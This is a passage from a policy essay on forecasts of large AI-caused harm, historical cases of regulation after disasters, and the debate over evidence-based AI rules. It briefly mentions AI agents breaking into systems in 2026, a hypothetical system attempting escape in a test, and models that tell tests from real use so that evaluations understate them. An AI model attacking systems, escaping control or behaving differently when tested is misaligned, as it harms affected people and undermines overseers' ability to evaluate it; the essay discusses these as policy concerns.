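The survey closed about 24.5 years before the end of 2050. If the rate is constant, a 62 percent chance over that time works out to about 4 percent a year, or one event every 25 years on average. At that rate, the chance is 16 percent by the end of 2030 and 31 percent by the end of 2035.

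The rate hardly changes, which is a little odd because most people expect AI to become far more capable. Forecasters may think that better defences and rules will roughly cancel out the extra danger. Or they may be uncertain about the rate itself. If no large harm has happened by 2035, that is some evidence that the danger was lower than people feared, so a sensible forecaster would expect less harm in the following years, even if AI was improving.

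The panel thought much larger disasters were far less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The median expert's figure for 2050 falls to 1 percent if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and rises to 5 percent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work.

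### The MIT study of 24 risks

A second survey seems much more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and the team, based partly at MIT, published the results in June 2026.

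The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to loss of control, and each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible damage.

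If organisations took no additional AI-specific precautions, 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level. AI systems with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and concentration of power at 18 percent.

The experts also considered a world in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12 percent, and the figure for competition between developers fell from 17 percent to 7 percent. Five risks were still above 10 percent, and all 24 were at 5 percent or more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. The experts may well believe this, but the scenario does not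 test it, because it combines voluntary efforts with government ones and different experts may have imagined quite different measures.

### Why the two surveys are hard to reconcile

The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 18 risks depends on how the risks are correlated. If each had a 10 percent chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent, if they were independent, and 10 percent if they always happened together. In the actual estimates, the highest single figure is 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities, and the combined chance can't be lower than that because one catastrophe is enough. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. For instance, a race between developers makes both accidents and cyberattacks more likely.

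Even the lowest possible figure from the MIT panel conflicts with LEAP's forecast. The panel gave a 21.5 percent chance by 2030 to a catastrophe from one kind of risk, while LEAP's experts gave about 16 percent by 2031 to a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An event that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so a consistent forecaster can't think the larger event is more likely.

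This is probably largely because the MIT study did not require the harm to come from a single event. If its experts added up losses over five years, a harm costing $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so AI-driven fraud worldwide could reach that level if it made up a large enough share of all fraud. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

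One panellist found the scale absurd, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The panellist objected that if 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lose a year's work to AI, the damage is already over $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. At the same salary, two million people out of work for a year would lose $100 billion. That would be a serious social problem, but very different from a million deaths, and the figure excludes any gains to other people.

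Intangible harm is harder still to compare. The study's examples include the collapse of democracy worldwide and a permanent authoritarian government. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such an outcome might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, but their scale puts it in the same category as a $100 billion loss. In a separate LEAP question about democracy, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be an enormous harm, but it would not count as an event with 50 deaths.

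The way the MIT experts answered may also have raised their estimates. Someone with no idea how bad a harm will be might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20 percent on catastrophe. The study also reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. If nine people say 2 percent and one says 90 percent, the average is about 11 percent, but the median is 2 percent.

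The choice of experts may also have skewed the ratings. The team could track two of its four recruitment channels, where 163 of the 826 people it invited completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and those who rate only their own speciality may be especially worried about it. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

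Specialists often give higher estimates than superforecasters for extreme outcomes. But LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher estimate than its experts for the smaller event, so specialists are not the only ones who believe in the danger.

LEAP is a much better guide than the MIT study to large harm in a single incident. The MIT study is more useful for ranking risks, and as a reminder that thinly spread harm could add up to more harm than any single disaster.

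### Prediction sites

Forecasters on sites open to anyone give higher chances than LEAP. In October 2025, 141 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance that an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. Forty-one forecasters gave a 40 percent chance of one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

In July 2025, bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that AI's own actions would cause an incident with at least $1 billion in damage at 34 percent by the end of 2026 and 71 percent by the end of 2030. The market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, counts each death as $10 million in damage.

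A constant rate makes these easier to compare, though it is only a rough device:

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, public | 50 deaths or $100 billion by end of 2050 | 35% | 2% |
| LEAP, experts | Same | 62% | 4% |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Same | 70% | 5% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | 40% | 8% |
| Manifold | $1 billion, or 100 deaths, by end of 2030 | 71% | 23% |
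| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 | 80% | 26% |

The lower financial threshold probably explains much of the gap between LEAP and the bottom two rows, because a single software failure can cost $1 billion, while very few events cost $100 billion. The threshold can't explain why the larger Metaculus event has twice the rate of LEAP's, even though that event is more severe and excludes deliberate misuse, so those two groups of forecasters disagree.

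I would put more weight on LEAP, because the Metaculus figure comes from only a few dozen self-selected people and changes a lot. In an older snapshot of the same question, 36 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance. The forecast for the smaller event has been steadier. Metaculus earlier put it at 75 percent with 135 forecasters, although their average answer was 64 percent.

The record so far can't settle the matter either. The chance of four years without an event would be about 30 percent if the annual chance of one were 26 percent, and about 85 percent if it were 4 percent.

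### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters with excellent records can disagree widely about the risk of an AI calamity. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked six of its members how likely one was, their answers ranged from 1 to 40 percent, which the group combined into an estimate of 9.7 percent. One member's own estimate varied between 0.2 and 20 percent. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

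In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of human extinction from AI rest on no validated model, so a precise-looking number may be only a guess. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their criticism applies less to forecasts of an event that kills 50 people, since industrial accidents have done that many times. But there is no long record of AI causing such events, so forecasters still have to guess how likely it is to cause one.

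In an earlier tournament, AI did better on benchmarks than forecasters had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If forecasters still underestimate AI's progress, they may also underestimate the danger, although faster progress helps defenders too.

All of the human forecasts above also predate the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This shows how worried they are, but not how likely they think large harm is.

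The Forecasting Research Institute now has AI models make weekly forecasts for a dashboard called AIRO. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that AIRO puts the chance of the largest catastrophes at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. These figures are close to LEAP's, but the agreement may mean little. The models search the web before answering, so they can read what human forecasters have said (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

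### Whether harm or rules will come first

Suppose large harm arrives at a yearly rate a, and adequate rules at a yearly rate b, independently of each other. In any short period, the chances of the two are in the ratio a to b. So whenever the first of them arrives, the chance that it is harm is

a/(a + b)

If rules take five years on average, b is 1/5, or 20 percent a year. With LEAP's 4 percent for harm, the chance that harm comes first is 4/24, or 17 percent. If rules take 20 years on average, b is 5 percent, and the chance is 4/9, or 44 percent.

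| Yearly rate of harm | Rules take 5 years on average | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (LEAP experts) | 17% | 29% | 44% |
| 8% (Metaculus, larger event) | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 26% (Metaculus, smaller event) | 57% | 72% | 84% |

LEAP's figures imply that rules are more likely than not to come before the harm, even if they take 20 years. But if rules take even five years, the smaller event is more likely to come first, going by the Metaculus figure.

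The formula has no time limit, so these chances include harm that comes decades from now. With a 4 percent annual chance of harm, the chance that harm comes within the next five years and before rules do is 12 percent if rules take five years on average and 16 percent if they take 20. Faster legislation makes a much bigger difference over longer periods.

LEAP also offers a rough guide to b. Its experts put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. These forecasts imply a rate of roughly 16 percent a year, which would make the chance of harm coming first about one in five.

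But blocking one release is much easier than making adequate rules. An official might do it under an old law and never do it again. The June export controls on Anthropic's models show how informal such action can be, though they did not count in the survey because the models had already been released. Adequate rules would also have to cover the harm that happens. The causes the experts think most likely include infrastructure errors and military systems, and a law on frontier model releases might not cover either. For a harm that nobody is preparing a rule against, b is close to zero and the chance that harm comes first is close to 100 percent.

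### Why harm and rules are not independent

Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events, such as near misses, to bring protective laws before any disaster on the scale of 10 percent of the world's population. If they are right, rules will tend to come faster as the danger grows.

Near misses can lower the chance that harm comes before rules, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true rate of harm is equally likely to be 8 percent a year or practically zero, for an average of 4 percent. If rules arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year in both cases, the chance that harm comes first is 22 percent. If near misses in the 8 percent case raise the rate of rules there to 18 percent, the chance falls to 15 percent.

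Rules could also arrive more slowly in the dangerous world. LEAP forecasters, both optimists and pessimists, wrote that faster AI progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. If the chance of rules arriving in that world is only 5 percent a year, perhaps because governments fear losing a race, the chance that harm comes first rises to 31 percent.

LEAP's 4 percent a year may be too low for this formula, which uses the rate of harm before adequate rules exist. Forecasters looking ahead to 2050 presumably allowed for rules that would reduce harm along the way. If rules take ten years on average to arrive and then halve the rate of harm, the rate before them would have to be about 6 percent a year to reach 62 percent by 2050. The chance that harm comes before rules would then be 37 percent instead of 29 percent. That correction may be too large, because a 6 percent rate would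 also mean more harm by 2031 than the experts predicted.

Partial rules lower the chance that harm comes first. If state disclosure laws and better company practice cut the rate of large harm from 4 percent to 3 percent a year while Congress is still deciding, and adequate rules take ten years on average, that chance falls from 29 percent to 23 percent.

A disaster does not guarantee that adequate rules will follow. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response would be insufficient. In December 2024, 22 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient response at 69 percent.

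## Whether lawmakers act before a disaster, and whether they should

Some history supports the Metaculus forecasters who expect a weak response to an AI disaster. Disasters often lead to new rules, but some very large ones have led to few. Governments have also occasionally acted before most of the harm happened. How much evidence they should have before acting is a separate question.

### Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19

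The Chernobyl disaster produced rules quickly. Reactor 4 exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft both within five months because it already had the experts and the Soviet Union was already a member.

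Other nuclear accidents had less effect on international law, and the size of an accident does not reliably predict the rules that follow it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation. It led to better operator training and stricter American regulation, but no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it produced only a non-binding action plan.

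Governments acted on ozone depletion before most of the harm occurred. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of these substances compared with 1990 levels. The atmosphere was already damaged by 1987, but most of the skin cancer this would have caused was still years away.

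The ozone hole was only one cause of the Montreal Protocol. The UN's environment agency had already built a legal framework, and DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes, so the company no longer had much reason to object.

COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to far fewer rules than one might expect. Countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and finished it in 2025, but it has no direct enforcement and the United States is not taking part. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, discusses gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts had worried about this research before the pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but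 even a small chance that it did might have seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

In the two successes, people agreed on the cause, the harm crossed borders, a trusted international body already existed, and somebody had a workable remedy ready. An international body also existed before the pandemic, but governments disagreed about the cause and put their own populations first. These are a handful of famous cases, so they can't show which condition matters most.

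### Tobacco, oil and the first internet worm

Governments can also be slow to act when the evidence is good. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom, describes several such cases, including tobacco. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and in 1966 cigarette packets had to carry a line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that single line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules also overrode stronger state ones, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done for AI.

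The tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of what they knew came out through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement in 1998. The companies paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

Oil companies also had early evidence. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt the ice caps, and described a 25 percent rise in its concentration by 2000 as realistic. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. If a company holds the best evidence about its own product, a government that waits for evidence partly lets the company choose when regulation starts.

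Bommasani and colleagues warn against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. So far the warning seems fair, because several heads of AI companies have asked for more government oversight, while tobacco executives told the public there was nothing to worry about.

The Morris worm may be their closest parallel to the events of 2026. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak computer security since at least 1976. A court convicted Morris under a general computer fraud law, but nobody rebuilt the network's foundations, and the weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial.

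| Danger | Starting point | Main rule that followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents that cross borders | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Ozone loss | Hypothesis in 1974, hole found in 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years from the hypothesis, 2 from the hole |
| Deaths in car crashes | Volvo's three-point seat belt, 1959 | US requirement for new cars, 1968 | 9 years |
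| Smoking | American Cancer Society study, 1954 | US warning label, 1966 | 12 years |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, from late 2019 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | More than 5 years |
| Insecure networks | Morris worm, 1988 | No structural reform | None to measure |

Public opinion can be slow to change even when a rule works. In 1984, 16 years after the US government required seat belts in new cars, 65 percent of Americans in a Washington Post poll still opposed mandatory seat belt laws.

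### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that people expect to move governments to act. Some people who worry about AI hope for one, because they think politicians won't take an abstract danger seriously.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a problem becomes hard to deny, a solution is available, and the politics are favourable at the same time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 harmed nobody, but it helped create these conditions. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The EU then amended its draft AI Act, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. But the international summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

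*Will there be warning shots?* gives two main reasons for doubt. First, warnings tend to be unclear. The damage an AI system does is not proportional to how close it is to superintelligence. An early system might try to escape in a contrived test and fail, which is easy to dismiss, and when a later system tries a little harder, it is no longer news. Second, people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter model.

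The argument about old news depends on the harm growing in small steps, and is easy to believe after a year in which AI agents broke into hundreds of systems. The argument about wrong lessons is more speculative, but attackers' use of AI tends to increase demand for AI in defence. Using AI in defence is sometimes the right response, as with the PHP flaws.

It can also be unclear whether an event was a warning about AI. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and it was uncertain whether the attackers had used AI. The strike on a school in Minab killed far more people than any other event that might count as a warning, but nobody has established what part AI played, which makes it hard to write a law in response.

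Others think no disaster is necessary, because politicians should act once they understand that a danger threatens their own lives. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 support this view, since countries agreed to them before any major disaster in either place. Nuclear weapons, the comparison its supporters favour, are a weaker example. Governments understood the weapons' power before anyone had set one off, but they responded by building them as fast as they could. In AI, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both became law before any clear case of large AI-caused harm. Legislatures can evidently act on understanding alone, although their rules for the most advanced models are fairly light so far.

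### What governments did after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face breach met some of the conditions for a warning shot. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so nobody had to argue about the cause, and legislators already had ideas for bills. But the damage was small, and AI has no international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Congress reacted within days, at least on paper, with the AI Kill Switch Act. In July thousands of AI company employees also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to get involved in regulating AI, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and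 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth it and asked the government to help with international coordination.

On September 14, President Trump responded by calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance told reporters he felt a "bit weird" about companies begging for regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain why thousands of the companies' employees, who would gain much less from such rules, had also asked for regulation.

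Trump's position then shifted several times:

- In September he and company heads signed the voluntary accord on safety. After a summit that month, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026).
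- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Reuters carried the remark in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).
- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

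Trump's tone changed more than his policy did. The June export controls on Anthropic's model, the accord and the task force's request for outside auditors all leave the decision with the administration. Someone who believes that a strong president is the best guardrail could support all three and still oppose a statute. Trump may therefore have concluded from the incidents that AI needs some control without concluding that Congress should write the rules.

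Congress had passed none of the three main federal AI bills by early December. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would go much further than the disclosure laws in California and New York. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned in September that legislators sometimes respond with too many rules, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026).

Britain chose to begin with diplomacy. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, which Britain intends to pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.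 Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, but a British AI bill would come after the international principles, if it comes at all.

By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, there were bills, a task force and a diplomatic proposal, but no binding national law in the US or Britain. Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions in about the same time, but they were responding to a far worse accident and had the support of an agency. Most of the other rules in the table took years, so it is too early to say that the warnings of 2026 failed. It is also hard to know how much of the political response the incidents caused, because voters were already worried about data centres and jobs before the November elections.

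### The evidence dilemma

Even if governments usually wait for a disaster, they might be right to wait for better evidence than they have now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected when the danger arrives.

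This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but the report gives more specific reasons why evidence on AI comes late. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Researchers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Tests before release also miss faults that appear in use. In one experiment, developers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

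Companies know things that governments don't, including what problems came up during development. This part of the dilemma exists because companies have not shared evidence they already have, so better science would not solve it.

Acting too early is also risky. Some laws, including SB 53, cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve models by giving them more computing time to answer. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

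How much evidence a government needs depends partly on what the rule would cost. Suppose a harm would cost H, a rule would prevent a fraction f of it, and the rule itself would cost C. If p is the chance that the harm happens without the rule, then the rule is worth having when

p > C/(fH)

In an invented example, the possible harm is $100 billion. A licensing system costs $5 billion and prevents half the harm, so it is justified only if the chance of the harm is above 10 percent. A reporting duty costs $50 million and prevents a twentieth of the harm, so a chance above 1 percent is enough. Someone who puts the chance at 3 percent should support the reporting duty and oppose licensing for now. Reporting would also help people estimate the chance of the harm, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

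The formula treats every loss as money, so it is a poor guide if the harm is irreversible or if hardly anyone agrees on p. But it explains why people can consistently demand strong evidence for one rule and little for another.

### The case for a high standard

Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. They made this argument in September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a stricter California bill than SB 53. They feared that a major law written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

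They still wanted governments to act. Their article also calls for more transparency from developers, early-warning systems, and reports of harm after release. Newsom vetoed the bill that month, saying regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

Critics of the bill used similar language. Transformer observed at the time that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. Their position implied that laws should ignore such risks until someone had demonstrated them. The 2024 article doesn't go that far, but a legislator could easily have quoted it to justify doing nothing.

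The case is strongest for rules that are hard to reverse or that shut products out of the market. Colorado's legislature, for example, wrote a broad AI law and then had to abandon much of it. The case is weaker where the evidence would have to include the disaster itself. Bommasani and colleagues make this point in the California report, which shares several authors with the 2024 article. They argue that people can predict the great damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and that evidence can include simulations, tests and comparisons with other industries. They also cite the British government's Stern Review of climate change, which used economic models to estimate that inaction could cost 5 percent of world output a year and action about 1 percent.

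### The reply from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. Biases in published AI research mean that some risks will always look under-studied. A government could also wait indefinitely if it won't require disclosure until there is proof of harm, and that proof is in documents that companies don't have to disclose.

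They compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and the climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The comparison shows that demands for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that they are one in the AI debate. The evidence on smoking was strong by 1965, whereas the evidence on catastrophic AI risk was thin in 2024.

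They also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known about these ties, but having a stake in an AI company doesn't make someone's argument for caution less sound.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between rules of substance, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, and rules of process, which govern how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a rule of substance and requiring a nutrition label is a rule of process. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone rules of substance, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt rules of process sooner, because these rules produce the missing understanding.

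They list 15 objectives for such rules. For example, governments could require developers to:

- register frontier systems, including those they don't plan to release;
- have independent outsiders assess the risks and publish their methods and findings;
- document how they would shut a system down;
- report serious incidents promptly.

Another objective is to let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. This is meant to counter an incentive to leave dangers unrecorded. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and a careful engineer who does so can create a legal problem. If every developer had to keep such records and courts could compare them, the company with the least documentation would be at a disadvantage.

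When Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had at least partly met 14 of the 15 objectives. Britain and the United States had each fully met only one, by setting up a government AI institute. Two US state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, have since covered several more.

### Objections to process rules

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that these duties would burden developers. They answer that process rules usually cost much less than bans, and that the leading companies have already promised to do most of what the rules would require. Their answer is persuasive for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a small company that has promised nothing, so the duties need a size threshold. A crude threshold does less damage here than in a ban, since at worst some companies would fill in unnecessary forms.

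The other objection is that reporting will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how a democracy should work. They are right in principle, but the information could also mislead policymakers. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A competitor that searched a thousandth as many would probably find fewer, and a legislator who compared the two totals might punish the company that had searched more. Reports would therefore have to include how thoroughly a company searched as well as what it found.

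The distinction between substantive and procedural rules is not always clear. New York's original ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk was clearly substantive, and a requirement to publish a safety framework is clearly procedural. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is harder to classify because it limits what a company can do only if the regulator refuses approval.

Process rules can also take the place of stronger ones. The 1966 warning on cigarette packets was a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense, and the industry preferred it to anything tougher. AI disclosure laws could have the same effect if legislators treat them as sufficient.

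### How process rules could help informal correction

Many process rules would help researchers, journalists and companies correct problems with AI, although the argument about rules often assumes that a government must choose between regulation and this informal correction. Such rules give outsiders more information to examine and insiders more protection when they speak up. They also give companies a stronger reason to fix faults, because their records may become public.

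Reporting duties could help developers notice harms sooner. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw in late May to a body that alerted other developers, Anthropic might have started searching its own records about eight weeks earlier. An earlier search would not have prevented the break-ins of January and April, but it would have revealed them sooner. Such a duty would have to cover near misses, since nobody had been hurt in May.

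Companies may also report more if the body that collects the reports can't punish them. In American aviation, for example, pilots and others send confidential accounts of safety incidents to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. But journalists and campaigners, whose pressure has often got harms fixed, learn less from confidential reports. One solution would be to keep reports of near misses confidential and publish reports of actual harm.

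Outside researchers need information about AI models and permission to test them. In a 2024 index, major AI developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that disclosures often go to the public, not only to officials, because citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to identify harm. They also support a legal safe harbour for outside testers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates requested in an open letter in March 2024.

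Whistleblower protection helps where outsiders have no access, as with unreleased models. The California report suggests that legislators consider protecting reports of risky conduct that breaks no law, such as a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy. SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from certain employees and concern catastrophic dangers.

These measures mostly help people notice harms and give them reasons to correct them. They do little to contain a harm, or to address one that happens overnight. Governments may eventually need substantive rules for those dangers, and the 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues offers a way to prepare without first agreeing on how likely the dangers are. It proposes a blueprint that matches possible findings with possible responses. For instance, a law might state that if independent tests show a model can help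 untrained people make a dangerous pathogen, its developer must restrict access to it. Someone who thinks this will never happen loses little by agreeing to the law, because it would restrict access only if the tests showed otherwise.

AI companies' safety frameworks already contain conditions of this kind, but the companies can rewrite them. A condition set by a legislature would depend on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the results may understate what a model can do. To be safe, lawmakers would have to set the trigger well below the level of ability that worries them, and some companies would then complain that the rule had come too early.
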